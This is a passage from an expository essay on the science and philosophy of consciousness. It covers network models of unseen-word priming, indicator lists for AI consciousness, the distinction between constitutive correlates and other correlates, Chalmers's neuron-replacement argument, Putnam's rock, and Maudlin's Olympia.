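| "water" (fits "river") | 499 ms | 511 ms | 44.6 steps | 46.0 steps |
| "money" (fits the other meaning) | 547 ms | 520 ms | 47.9 steps | 46.8 steps |
| an unrelated word | 541 ms | 548 ms | 48.0 steps | 47.9 steps |

People responded faster only to "water" after consciously seeing "bank", but faster to both "water" and "money" when they had not consciously seen it. The network behaved the same way because each attractor it approached became stronger and easier to reach the next time, and the attractors shared a fixed amount of strengthening. When "bank" was presented for a long time, the network settled on the riverside meaning, which received most of the strengthening. When it was presented briefly, the network's activity passed near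 both meanings before returning to rest, so both received a share.

The match is only qualitative. Relative to the time for an unrelated word, the unseen word's effect was roughly half as large in the network as in people. The network also provides no independent check on awareness, because Mathis and Mozer defined settling as conscious perception and then showed that it goes with the behavior of people who are aware of a word.

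They used the same idea to explain how people can respond to something they never see. If a square of light flashes and two neighboring squares follow about 75 milliseconds later, people report only the neighbors. But when told to respond as soon as anything appears, they respond in about 160 milliseconds, as fast as when they see the first square. In the simulation, a second module responded to the first activity that reached it, while awareness required the activity to settle. The response took 51 steps when the first square went unseen and 51 to 54 when it was seen.

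A later model explains responses to unseen things without appealing to stability. It uses signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, and treats the activity of many neurons as a point in a space with many dimensions. In a two-dimensional example, the first number is the evidence for the letter A and the second is the evidence for B. A clear A typically produces (2, 0), a clear B produces (0, 2), and an empty screen produces (0, 0). Suppose a faint A produces (0.8, 0.2), which is 0.8 from "nothing", 1.2 from "A" and 2.0 from "B". When people are asked whether they saw anything, they pick the nearest of the three possibilities and answer "nothing". When they have to choose between the letters, they pick the nearer letter and answer "A". The same activity thus leads to a correct guess and a sincere denial of having seen anything, as in blindsight.

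The researchers tested the model by showing people graded blends of two symbols at the limit of visibility. People's choices shifted roughly in proportion to the mixture when they did not see the blend, but switched abruptly from one symbol to the other when they did. The model had predicted this, but the older network seems to predict it too, since that network settles on one symbol when the symbol is seen and leaves both attractors partly active when it is not.

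Both models therefore show that some computation *could* produce the behavior, but they can't both be right about what separates seeing from not seeing. A test would need a case on which they disagree. Mathis and Mozer proposed two predictions. Strengthening the context word should reduce the effect of an unseen word on its other meaning, and people should respond less well to an unseen shape when they have to identify it than when they only have to notice it. If these predictions held, they would favor the network over models without these features, but the brain might still produce the same results in some other way. Mathis and Mozer recognized a similar limit in an experiment where people made a hurried guess at a blurred word before giving a considered answer. The considered answer was correct 99% of the time after a correct guess and 93% after a wrong one. Their network gave 100% and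 90%, because being forced to settle on an early answer affected its later one. But they point out that some third factor, such as how clearly the person saw that word, might have affected both of the person's answers.

### A list of indicators

Researchers now also use computational correlates to assess artificial systems. Simon and Long (2023), in *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*, summarize a report that Patrick Butlin and Robert Long led with 17 co-authors. Its method is to identify the computational properties that are important according to leading scientific theories of consciousness, then check whether a given AI system has them. For workspace theory, these properties include specialized modules working in parallel, a workspace with limited capacity, and the broadcast of its contents to all the modules. For higher-order theories, they include a mechanism that monitors the system's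 own perceptions and separates reliable ones from noise.

Butlin, Long and others set out the current form of the proposal in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025). They treat the indicators as evidence that makes it more or less likely that a system is conscious, not as a definition of consciousness. How much an indicator changes one's estimate depends on how probable one considers the theory it comes from. Researchers can therefore proceed without first agreeing on a theory, but any weaknesses in the theories carry over to the list. For example, if workspace theory is wrong, finding a workspace in a machine is little evidence that the machine is conscious.

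The approach also relies on computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness. It takes no indicators from integrated information theory, which is incompatible with this view. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* weighs functionalism against biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on features of living things, and expresses doubt that we are in a position to judge whether any particular AI is conscious.

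### From brain activity to computation

The evidence for these theories comes largely from brains, so each indicator depends on an inference from what neurons do to what they compute. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge this inference. Both theories they tested have a mathematical or computational core, which is difficult to test directly, and a proposal about where and how the brain implements it. The experiment tested the proposals about implementation, so a supporter whose prediction fails can keep the core and change the proposal.

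Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that consciousness depends on a workspace, and 60% likely that a workspace would make the prefrontal cortex ignite in a burst of activity both when a picture appears and when it vanishes. Suppose also that this pair of bursts would never occur without a workspace. When the second burst fails to appear, the probability of a workspace should fall from 50% to 29%. If they had been 90% sure that a workspace would produce both bursts, it should have fallen to 9%. The recordings are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about which activity carries out the computation. Someone who was never confident that updating a workspace requires a visible burst has much less reason to give up the theory.

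The same activity can also fit several computations. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the main lesson of the Cogitate study is about measurements rather than theories, because some higher-order theories share workspace theory's prediction about the prefrontal cortex. In those theories, the prefrontal cortex supplies what we see instead of broadcasting it. Finding the content there would have supported both kinds of theory, and the failure to find orientation there counts against both. Similarly, a high score on the perturbational complexity index shows that many areas respond to a pulse in different ways, which would be expected of both a workspace and a system with high integrated information.

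The Cogitate recordings also bear on the persistence theory, which the study was not designed to test. Activity at the back of the cortex distinguished faces from objects for as long as the picture was shown, as the theory requires if that activity is a module's output. But information about which way a face was turned was weak and faded after half a second, though people presumably continued to see the face's orientation. On the same assumption, this counts against the theory. A defender could reply that the electrodes missed the cells that carry orientation, or that the module's output lies elsewhere. Evaluating these replies would require independent evidence about what the cells do, which an intervention on the supposed output would provide.

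A program may be able to tell from prefrontal activity that someone is looking at a face even if other parts of the brain make no use of that information. Researchers have used fMRI activity in parietal and frontal areas, as well as in the visual pathway, to decode pictures that people did *not* consciously see. Decoders trained on pictures that people did see also worked on the unseen ones. Finding information in frontal areas is therefore not enough to show that the brain is broadcasting it in the way that workspace theory requires. The consortium did not treat decoding as a critical test of integrated information theory, because that theory concerns the causal effects a system has on itself, not what an outside observer can read from it.

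## Why a constitutive correlate must not depend on an observer

Activity that accompanies an experience may be part of what the experience consists in, help cause it, follow from it, or merely indicate that it is there. *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness* (Aru, Bachmann and colleagues, 2012) and *The 'correlates' in neural correlates of consciousness* (2012) both warn that comparing seen with unseen stimuli does not separate these roles.

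### Constituents, prerequisites, consequences and markers

A *prerequisite* helps to produce an experience without being part of it. A magnetic pulse to the back of the head sometimes makes a person see a brief flash of light. Aru and colleagues describe an experiment in which the flash was 15% more likely if the pulse arrived at one phase of a brain rhythm of about ten cycles a second than at the opposite phase. The phase before the pulse affects whether the person sees a flash, but it can't be part of seeing it because it comes before the flash.

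A *consequence* follows from an experience. Some cells in the medial temporal lobe fire when a person reports recognizing a picture and stay silent otherwise, so reliably that one can tell from their firing alone whether the person saw the picture. Yet people who have lost this part of the brain still see from moment to moment. They cannot remember what they saw, so the firing probably has to do with storing a memory.

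A *marker* is any evidence that someone is conscious, whatever its role. In *On the dangers of conflating strong and weak versions of a theory*, Michel and Lau (2020) cite the P3b, a brain wave detected by scalp electrodes. Supporters of workspace theory took it for a neural correlate, but later experiments found that the wave and consciousness can each occur without the other. Doctors can still use it as a sign of consciousness in some patients.

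A *constituent* of an experience is all or part of what the experience consists in. Nobody has an uncontroversial example, so Michel and Lau use water, which consists of H2O. They require a constituent to be both necessary and sufficient for the experience. A particular group of cells is unlikely to be necessary, since the brain has other cells that can do the same job. A computation could meet the requirement more easily, because different groups of cells might carry out the same one.

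Integrated information theory proposes a constituent of consciousness, because it identifies each experience with a structure of integrated information. Related measures distinguish waking people from unconscious ones, but Michel and Lau object to using this fact to defend the identity. People who are awake also think and remember more, and the measures may reflect that difference instead.

### What removing and stimulating can show

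In *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, Miller (2014) asks whether any experiment could distinguish the constituents of consciousness from its other correlates. He imagines a technique that silences or activates any chosen group of cells without doing other damage. The closest existing technique is optogenetics, in which researchers use light to control genetically altered cells. So far, they have used it mainly in animals.

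Miller compares the silencing of cells to Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks out of a tower until it falls. Each block is some activity that correlates with an experience, and the tower stays up as long as the person has the experience. If the experimenter removes blocks until removing any other would make the tower fall, the remaining blocks are a minimally sufficient set, as in Chalmers's definition of a neural correlate. But some of them may be prerequisites, which the constituents need for their input, and some of the removed blocks may have been constituents that had a backup. The minimal set can therefore include activity that isn't part of the experience and leave out activity that is.

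Stimulation has a similar weakness. Activating a silent group of cells may produce an experience only because those cells excite others. Miller's best proposal combines the two methods. The experimenter first silences everything that correlates with the experience, then activates one group at a time while the rest stay silent. If the experience appears, the active group very likely includes a constituent, since the other candidates are all off. Even this would not reveal every constituent, because once the experience is present, activating a redundant constituent or an uninvolved group changes nothing. Miller also allows that isolated cells might take on a role they never have in a normal brain.

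Such experiments also depend on what people report. Overgaard and Kirkeby-Hinrup (2021) point out in *Finding the neural correlates of consciousness will not solve all our problems* that researchers correlate brain recordings with reports, which only stand in for the experience. If the silenced cells included some needed for reporting, a person could have the experience but be unable to report it.

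### Mutual manipulability

In 2007, the philosopher Carl Craver proposed *mutual manipulability* as a test for whether a part's activity belongs to the mechanism for what the whole does. It belongs if changing the part's activity can change the whole's, and changing the whole's activity can change the part's. Heart muscle passes this test. If a drug weakens the muscle, the heart pumps less blood, and if exercise makes the heart pump more, the muscle works harder.

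The test excludes some correlates of seeing. Stopping a person's heart ends their visual experience, but changing what they see from stripes to a face hardly affects the heartbeat, so the heartbeat is only a background condition. Cells in the medial temporal lobe fail the other half of the test, because their firing changes with what the person sees, but the person still sees without them.

Craver's test works less well when parts influence each other. V1 and later visual areas send signals to each other, so changing either one can affect the other. V1 could therefore pass both halves of the test even if it were only a prerequisite for seeing. It is also unclear what it would mean to change the brain by changing the experience. An experimenter who shows someone a new picture changes the brain directly, and the experience changes with it. Critics call such an intervention "fat-handed" because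 it changes the part and the whole at once. Finally, the test applies to things already known to be parts of the whole. One can see that the muscle is part of the heart, but researchers are still trying to find out which brain activity is part of an experience.

### Difference makers

In *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, Klein, Hohwy and Bayne (2020) suggest searching for *difference makers* instead of neural correlates. Let *R* be the activity in some part of the brain, with possible patterns *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on, and let *E* be some aspect of experience, with possible values *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on. *R* is a difference maker for *E* if some intervention on *R* would change *E*. A full statement has the form "*R*₁ rather than *R*₂ makes it the case that the person has *E*₁ rather than *E*₂."

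These contrasts matter when many cells jointly encode what a person sees. In a population of cells that encodes faces, one change in the pattern might make a face look older and another might make it look friendlier, so no group of cells is "the correlate" of looking friendly. A difference maker may also work only in certain conditions. Klein and colleagues imagine someone who feels a suffocating paranoia only when they both believe the police are at the door and have smoked marijuana. Removing either one would end the feeling. They think researchers searching for neural correlates overlook such cases because they treat consciousness like a Lite-Brite, a toy in which each colored peg lights up one spot regardless of the other pegs.

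The definition is so broad that a banana in good light counts as a difference maker for seeing yellow. Klein and colleagues offer two replies. One is to count only constitutive difference makers, but that requires already knowing how to recognize them. They prefer to count the banana but rank it low. Many changes to a banana don't change its color, and a distracted person may not notice it at all. By contrast, changing the activity in V4, a visual area involved in color, should change the color a person sees even if everything else stays fixed.

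A difference maker is therefore better evidence than a correlate, because it shows what one could change to alter an experience. But even a very tight and specific difference maker could be a cause of the experience instead of part of it. Klein and colleagues leave that question to a theory that researchers would look for after cataloging the difference makers. The theory would explain why they make the differences they do, much as the discovery of DNA explained earlier findings about genes and traits. If some computation turns out to be constitutive of consciousness, the case for it will have to come partly from such a theory.

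### Replacing a brain cell by cell

The best-known argument that computation could do more than accompany consciousness is a thought experiment that Chalmers developed in the mid-1990s. It supports his principle of *organizational invariance*. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) states this principle as the claim that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have qualitatively identical experiences. A system's functional organization includes its inputs and outputs and how its internal parts affect one another.

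Suppose the principle is false, and a silicon copy of your brain, organized in the same way, would have no experience. Now imagine replacing your neurons one at a time with silicon chips. Each chip responds to incoming signals exactly as the old neuron would have, so every brain in the series from yours to the copy reasons and behaves as yours does. Somewhere along the series, experience would have to vanish suddenly or fade gradually. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would eliminate it entirely, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. If it faded, someone in the middle of the series would have only a faint pinkish experience where you see bright red. Because their brain is organized like yours, they would sincerely say that they see bright red. They would be alert and rational, yet wrong about almost everything they experience. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes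 that experience would not fade.

In a second version, the copies have different experiences from yours, such as blue where you see red. Two brains somewhere in the series would differ in only a small proportion of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. If both versions of those parts were installed in your head with a switch between them, flipping the switch back and forth would make a tomato look red, then blue, then red again. You would notice nothing, because your beliefs and memories would develop exactly as they would have without the switch. Chalmers thinks you would have to notice a change that large.

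The chips and the neurons share little besides a pattern of influences, so if Chalmers is right, experience accompanies that pattern. A computation that captured the whole pattern would then be sufficient for the experience. This does not show that experience *consists in* the computation, and Chalmers himself thinks that only a law of nature connects the two. Someone who wants to go further could argue that the simplest explanation of why they always occur together is that they are identical.

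The most serious objection is that the thought experiment guarantees its own result. The chips preserve your judgments whatever happens to your experience, so your failure to notice a change is no evidence that nothing changed. If experience depends on the chemistry of neurons, replacing them would remove the experience and leave the judgments in place. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) uses the term "critical level" for the coarsest level of description that keeps everything consciousness depends on. The chips keep the signals between neurons and discard the chemistry inside them. This preserves experience only if the critical level is no finer than the signals, which anyone who thinks experience depends on the chemistry would deny.

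Chalmers can reply that if a rational person's judgments about their experience could be so wrong, we would have little reason to trust our own. The opponent can answer that such judgments are reliable in brains made of neurons and may not be in brains made of chips. Anyone who holds that the material matters must therefore accept that a rational person could be this wrong about their experience, but the argument does not refute the view. Carrying out the replacement wouldn't settle the question, because the patient would report that nothing had changed whether or not the material matters.

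The thought experiment does put a condition on the computation. A chip can replace a neuron only because its signals affect the surrounding neurons. A notebook describing what the neuron would do could not replace it, however accurate the description.

### The argument for the requirement

One can also argue for such a condition without the thought experiment, from three premises:

1. Whether a system is conscious does not depend on how others describe it.
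2. What constitutes its consciousness cannot then depend on how others describe it either.
3. A computation that exists only under a chosen description does depend on how others describe the system.

Such a computation therefore does not constitute consciousness. Ma and Kanai defend the same conclusion. They agree with critics of computational theories that labels imposed from outside cannot be the basis of consciousness, but they deny that every computation consists of such labels.

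Until the 1980s, many surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anesthesia, partly because they believed that newborns could not feel pain. If the surgeons were wrong, the babies were in pain whatever anyone believed or wrote. The first premise asserts this kind of independence. It allows descriptions to cause changes in experience, as when a doctor says that an injection will hurt and the patient then feels more pain. But it rules out a change in experience that results from redescribing a system without changing the system itself. The premise concerns only descriptions by others, so it is compatible with Cleeremans's principle of meta-representation, according to which whether a state is conscious depends on how the rest of the system represents it.

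The second premise needs care because of Miller's point about backups. If a constituent's presence depended on how people described the system, and another constituent always took over in its absence, the experience would stay the same. But a constituent should make a difference at least when its backups are missing. Redescribing the system would then change the experience, which the first premise rules out.

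The third premise is nearly true by definition, but it is hard to say which computations it covers. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) gives a clear case, in which an observer devises a code that groups a system's states so that the groups follow the steps of some computation. The groups belong to the observer's code, and if something disturbs the system, they need not behave as states of that computation would. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) claims much more broadly that computation is always computation for an observer. If that were right, the three premises would show that no computation is constitutive of consciousness. The argument therefore sets a condition that a computation would have to meet for a computational theory to be true, but it doesn't favor such theories.

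An observer-relative computation can still be a marker of consciousness. For example, the grid behind the perturbational complexity index depends on a threshold that researchers choose. Nothing in the patient's brain uses the grid, so it is not part of the patient's experience, but it may be good evidence that the patient is conscious.

### Is consciousness a matter of interpretation?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett seems to reject the first premise. He held that a system has beliefs and desires if one can reliably predict its behavior by treating it as a rational agent. One can predict a chess program's moves, for example, by assuming that it wants to win. He also denied that there is always a fact about what a person experienced at a given moment. If a red spot flashes on a screen and a green one flashes nearby a moment later, people report a single spot that moves and turns green partway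 across. The brain might have delayed the experience until it had registered the green spot, or the person might have experienced two flashes and immediately misremembered them. Dennett argued that nothing could settle which of these happened, and that there is no fact about which one did.

On Dennett's view, though, descriptions do not create the facts. If there is no fact about which account of the spots is right, choosing one does not make it right. And whether one could predict a system by treating it as rational is a fact about the system, even if nobody ever tries. Dennett's view conflicts with the premise only if what counts as a good prediction depends on the predictor's purposes, so that a system could be conscious for one purpose and unconscious for another. One might accept this about a thermostat's "belief" that the room is cold, but it is much harder to accept about a baby's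 pain.

The physicist Nir Lahav and the philosopher Zachariah Neemeh posed a more direct challenge in 2022, when they proposed a relativistic theory of consciousness. A passenger on a steadily moving train is at rest relative to the train and in motion relative to the platform, and there is no further fact about whether the passenger is "really" moving. Lahav and Neemeh suggest that consciousness is relative in a similar way. Alice has an experience of red relative to her own cognitive frame of reference, but there is only activity in her brain relative to the frame of Bob, who observes her from outside.

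On this theory, facts about Alice's consciousness hold only relative to a frame, so the first premise is false if it means that some such fact holds independently of every frame. But what is true in a frame does not depend on how anyone describes it. The passenger's speed relative to the platform is the same whatever anybody says about it, and Bob cannot take away Alice's experience in her own frame by relabeling her neurons. Restating the premise as a claim about the system's own frame therefore preserves the rest of the argument. The comparison with physics is also incomplete, because physicists have equations for converting speeds from one frame to another, but nobody has equations that convert firing rates into an experience of red.

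### Patterns that are there to be found

Dennett's 1991 paper "Real Patterns" raises a question about the third premise. Suppose that 900 dots in a row alternate between ten black and ten white, except that nine dots are the wrong color. Listing the color of every dot takes 900 binary digits. Stating the rule and the positions of the nine exceptions is much shorter, because ten digits can specify any of the 900 positions, so the exceptions take only 90. For Dennett, a pattern is real if a shorter description like this exists, whether or not anyone has found it. If each dot had been black or white at random, there would almost certainly be no description much shorter than the full list.

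People need a description to pick out the pattern, but the description does not make the pattern hold. The third premise applies only to computations that hold because of a description. The argument therefore does not exclude real patterns in this sense, which may include many computations that we can recognize only with the help of a theory.

However, Dennett's criterion is too weak to settle what constitutes consciousness. A long strip of paper printed with the odd-and-even machine's reports contains the same pattern as the reports themselves. The pattern is just as real on the paper, but no word on the strip influences the next. The three premises show that a constituent must hold independently of observers, but not that it must be causally effective, as intrinsic realization also requires. That second requirement needs separate support, such as the idea that a constituent of an experience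 makes a difference to it.

### Relations that no observer creates

The three premises don't imply that a constituent must lie entirely inside the system and be independent of its surroundings and past, though the word "intrinsic" can suggest this. If the sun caused one patch of red skin and a lamp caused another, only the first is a sunburn, even if the two patches have identical cells. Being a sunburn is a relation to a past event, and being a moon is a relation to a planet. Unlike being money, neither depends on what anyone says.

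A computation can be relational in the same way. A group of cells may encode the probability of rain partly because rain has affected those cells in the past. Ma and Kanai accept such relations if they are causal relations to the environment and not an interpreter's stipulation. They leave open whether these relations help determine what a system computes.

The difference matters for possible islands of awareness. If activity counts as a particular computation partly because of past input, a disconnected hemisphere might still carry out that computation, while an organoid with similar activity would not. Integrated information theory excludes dependence on past input because it counts only a system's causal power over itself. That restriction comes from the theory's assumptions about experience, and one can accept all three premises without it.

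## Whether any object can be described as running any program

The three premises imply that a computation that exists only under a chosen description cannot be part of what an experience consists in. Well-known arguments by Searle and the philosopher Hilary Putnam seem to show that all computations are of this kind. Searle argues that no physical fact makes something a computational state. Putnam offers a proof that any ordinary object, such as a rock, runs every program of a certain type.

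### Searle's wall

Searle's 1990 lecture *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* starts from Alan Turing's definition of computation, on which a machine rewrites 0s and 1s according to rules. A home computer contains no literal 0s or 1s, only things that engineers treat as 0s and 1s. The choice of material seems unlimited, and philosophers have described computers made of water pipes, of trained pigeons, and of cats, mice and cheese. Searle contrasts this with a carburetor, which has to produce a certain physical effect in an engine and so can't be made of just any material. A computer is defined by its *syntax*, the formal pattern of its symbols and the rules for changing them.

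If an object is a computer whenever 0s and 1s can be assigned to its states, then everything is a computer. Searle says that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same form as the program. A big enough wall would also be running any program that a brain runs. He thinks the deeper problem is that syntax "is not intrinsic to physics", because whether a state is a 0 depends on an observer, as does whether something is money.

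One could accept Searle's deeper claim, that computation is relative to an observer, without believing that the wall runs WordStar. Searle thought that a stricter definition of computation, requiring causal relations among a program's states, could probably exclude the wall. Chrisley (1995) notes that Searle makes a similar concession about causal and counterfactual notions in his 1992 book. Searle denied that a stricter definition would solve the problem, because a physical state would still be computational only relative to a role that someone had assigned to it.

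### Putnam's proof

Searle doesn't say which molecules in the wall correspond to which steps of WordStar, but Putnam gives a method for finding such a correspondence in any object, in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. Chalmers (1996) sets out Putnam's proof and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

A *finite automaton* is a machine with a finite number of states, like the one for odd and even. Putnam first argues that every ordinary open system, meaning one exposed to outside influences, implements every finite automaton that takes no input. His main assumption is that such a system is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings always affect it.

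Suppose a rock passes through the physical states s1, s2 and s3 in three successive minutes, and a program passes through the states A, B and A.

| Minute | State of the rock | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 to 12:01 | s1 | A |
| 12:01 to 12:02 | s2 | B |
| 12:02 to 12:03 | s3 | A |

If you count s1 and s3 as A, and s2 as B, the rock goes from A to B and back to A, so it "runs" the program. The rock never repeats a physical state, so no state has to count as both A and B. If you instead count s1 as A and both s2 and s3 as B, then during the same three minutes the rock runs a program that goes from A to B and stays in B. For a longer program, you divide the time into more intervals.

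If every object ran every program, it would be hard to defend the thesis that the right computation is enough for having a mind, which Chalmers calls computational sufficiency in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. Shagrir, in *Computation Implementation Cognition*, notes that a rock and a human being would have the same functional organization. If one automaton were sufficient for a toothache and another for the smell of coffee, the rock would have both experiences at once. One would have to accept this or give up computational sufficiency, as Putnam did. Computational correlates of consciousness would also be useless, because a computation that every object always carries out can't distinguish seeing a face from not seeing it.

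Chalmers asks what the rock would have done in other circumstances, rather than objecting that "s1 or s3" is an unnatural grouping. He doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could rule out such groupings. If the line depended on us, whether the rock had a mind would also depend on us.

### What the rock would have done

On Chalmers's account, a system implements an automaton only if, for every transition from a state A to a state B in the automaton's table, being in a physical state that counts as A would cause the system to enter one that counts as B. This must hold however the system came to be in A.

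The rock doesn't meet this requirement even for the transitions it went through. If the sun had come out at 12:01, the rock would have gone from s1 to a warmer state that Putnam's recipe doesn't cover. Putnam argued that the rock's state at one time determines what it does next, but his argument uses information about outside influences on the rock during the next interval. Chalmers replies that this is no more interesting than saying that the rock's next state is fixed if we fix it.

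The rock also has nothing that corresponds to the parts of the program that went unused. Suppose the program has two further states, C and D, and alternates between them if it starts in either one. No state of the rock counts as C, so nothing about the rock corresponds to the transition from C to D. The rock matches one *trace* of the program, the series of states the program goes through on one run. The strip of paper printed with the odd-and-even machine's reports matched that machine in the same way.

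Putnam had anticipated an appeal to counterfactuals and objected that they depend on vague judgments about which imaginary situations most resemble the actual one. Chalmers answers that he needs no such judgments, because his condition covers all, or nearly all, situations in which the system is in state A. The law of gravity likewise applies to any two bodies, and a force that appeared only between 12:00 and 12:07 today would not be a law.

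### Clocks, dials and notebooks

Chalmers then shows that an object can meet his condition easily. Suppose it contains a *clock*, a part that reliably goes through a series of new states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, a part that stays in whatever position it is in. The table shows how to count their combined states for the program with A, B, C and D.

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 |
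|---|---|---|---|
| **Dial at 1** | A | B | A |
| **Dial at 2** | C | D | C |

The dial is at 1, so the object goes through A, B and A. If the dial had been at 2, the object would have gone through C, D and C. As long as the clock doesn't run out of new states, every transition is reliable, including the ones that never occur. Chalmers therefore concedes that any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. He thinks most objects probably have both, since a pattern of radioactive decay could serve as the clock and a mark on the surface as the dial.

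He doesn't think this matters much, because such automata are too simple to describe a mind. Each state has only one possible successor, whereas what a person does next depends on what happens to them. A wind-up toy could go through the same series of states as a person without being able to respond to anything.

A rock is harder to describe as running a program that takes inputs. When the odd-and-even machine is in state E, an input of 1 moves it to O and an input of 0 leaves it in E. A clock moves to the same next state whichever input arrives, and that state can't count as both O and E.

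A notebook that records every input solves this problem. Chalmers calls such a part an *input memory* because it goes into a different state for every possible series of inputs. After the inputs 1, 0, 1, for example, the notebook contains "101". If you count the notebook as being in state O when it contains an odd number of 1s and in state E otherwise, each new input leads to the right state. The same method works for any automaton, because you can work out which state the automaton would be in after each series of inputs and count the notebook as being in that state.

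The system must also produce the right outputs, but this is a weak requirement. Chalmers imagines a simple device that outputs 0 whatever number it receives, and a second device that checks whether the number is prime before outputting 0 either way. If you add a notebook and a dial to the simple device, it implements the prime tester, although it never tests anything. It counts as an implementation only because of how someone matches notebooks to the prime tester's states. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive but accepts that it follows from his definition.

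Putnam argued that, for automata with inputs and outputs, functionalism reduces to behaviorism, the view that having a mind is only being disposed to behave in certain ways. Chalmers admits that this is nearly right if minds are finite automata. Two people who would behave alike in every circumstance would then have the same mental states, provided each carried a video camera and a dial.

### States with separate parts

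Chalmers concludes that finite automata are the wrong model, because each of their states is a single unit with no internal structure. He replaces them with *combinatorial-state automata*, whose states are lists of values, one for each part of the automaton. Each part has a rule that determines its next value from the current values of the parts and the inputs. A physical system implements the automaton only if it has a separate region for each part and the transitions hold for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur.

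Consider an automaton with two parts, X and Y, each of which is always 0 or 1. At every step, X and Y swap values.

| Present X and Y | Next X and Y |
|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the two halves of the rock each contain a reliable clock. The left half goes through states l1, l2 and l3 while the right half goes through r1, r2 and r3. If l1, l3 and r2 count as 1, and l2, r1 and r3 count as 0, the rock goes through "1, 0", "0, 1" and "1, 0", just as the automaton would.

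Combining l1 with r2 tests the third row of the table, because both halves then count as 1. Both should still count as 1 at the next step, but the left half goes to l2 and the right half to r3, which both count as 0. Each half follows its own clock regardless of the other, whereas X and Y depend on each other. Regrouping the halves' states can't create that dependence. The requirement quickly becomes severe with more parts. A hundred parts with two values each have about 10³⁰ combinations, and the system must make the right transition from every one.

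The notebook in each half would have to record the whole previous state of the system, including every notebook, because a record of that half's history alone isn't enough. In a system with three parts, each notebook would triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. Chalmers points out that it would soon be larger than the known universe.

Such a system would still satisfy his definition if it could exist, though he thinks it shouldn't count as running the program. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, or that each state be causally relevant, but he doesn't work out either idea. He also worries that the requirement for separate regions is too strict, because some computers store the same item in different places at different times. But he can't drop it, because one could then define the "parts" by regrouping states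 of the whole object, and any system that implemented the corresponding finite automaton would implement the combinatorial one too.

An account based on separate parts also covers people who can neither sense nor move. Their brains still contain many interdependent parts, so they can implement a complex automaton even without inputs or outputs. The same would apply to a disconnected hemisphere.

Chalmers accepts that descriptions are observer-relative in a weak sense. Every object implements a one-state automaton, most implement a two-state one, and a computer can run several programs at once, so we can choose which description to use. Shagrir argues that the possibility of implementing several complex automata at once still undermines computational sufficiency.

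For Searle's deeper claim to hold, the observer must also make the description true, and that seems wrong for the automaton with X and Y. The labels "0" and "1" are conventional, but whether one region's next state depends on the other's present state is a fact about the object. Ma and Kanai make a similar reply. They accept that a single series of states does not settle which computation is taking place, but argue that an organized range of *possible* series constrains the answer, and they propose to test for it by intervention. Searle could insist that nothing is a computation until somebody interprets it. The disagreement would then be largely about the word "computation", since a theory that ties consciousness to the pattern of dependence would not need that word.

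### Olympia

Chalmers's reply depends on what the rock would have done in other circumstances, which may have nothing to do with experience. A toothache happens at a particular time, and it seems odd that it should depend on events that never took place. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replaces Putnam's conclusion with a weaker one, that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. Chalmers can accept this, but if a robot felt pain during that run, and its unused transitions made no difference to what it felt, the rock would feel pain too, since it implements the same trace.

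In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) had already turned this doubt into an argument against computational theories. He asks how little a machine can do while still running a given program. His first machine, Klara, is a vast clockwork that reads and changes a row of water troughs, one at a time. A full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. Suppose that running a certain program on a certain arrangement of troughs is enough for Klara to have a toothache.

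Maudlin rearranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them. If Klara returns to a trough, he adds another at the right place and joins the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together. He then builds a second machine, Olympia, starting with an arm that moves along the row. The arm fills the troughs Klara would have filled and empties the ones Klara would have emptied. It would do the same whatever the troughs contained, so it isn't processing any information. Anyone who thinks consciousness requires a nontrivial computation must say that the arm alone has no toothache.

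Next, Maudlin adds the missing counterfactuals. At each trough he places a copy of Klara, stopped at the appropriate step by a block of wood between its gears. A chain runs from the block to a float in the trough. A latch holds the float at the level Klara would have found there until the passing arm releases it. If the water is at any other level, the float then moves and pulls out the block, and that copy of Klara takes over from the arm. Olympia now does what the program requires for any arrangement of troughs, so it runs the program, and on the computational theory it has a toothache.

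But when the troughs have the expected contents, none of the copies moves. Maudlin assumes that what a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity in that period. This activity is the same with or without the copies, yet the theory implies that the system has a toothache only when the copies are present.

Small changes make the conflict more vivid. One is to hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy without letting it touch them. The gears would now jam if a float moved, so Olympia no longer runs the program, and the toothache should disappear because of metal that touches nothing. Another is to let the chains slowly rust. Once they are too weak to pull out the blocks, the toothache should stop, though each run looks the same as the one before.

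Maudlin uses a pinball machine to answer the objection that changing the counterfactuals changes the physical process. If you remove some pins that the ball never touches, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons, although it would have behaved differently after a different push. Similarly, suppose that every neuron in a person's brain fires in exactly the same way during two recorded episodes, but that between them someone cut a connection that played no part in either. A computational theory would have to allow that the person could have been conscious only during the first episode.

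Maudlin concludes that running a program can't be sufficient for consciousness, though it might still be necessary. He doesn't claim that silicon or water pipes can't be conscious. Klein (2018), in *Computation, consciousness, and "computation and consciousness"*, points out that the argument, unlike Putnam's, doesn't need every object to run every program. Maudlin assumes that counterfactuals prevent this. The same counterfactual requirement that stops a rock from running every program therefore makes Olympia a problem. Chalmers acknowledges that Maudlin's argument needs a separate, detailed treatment.

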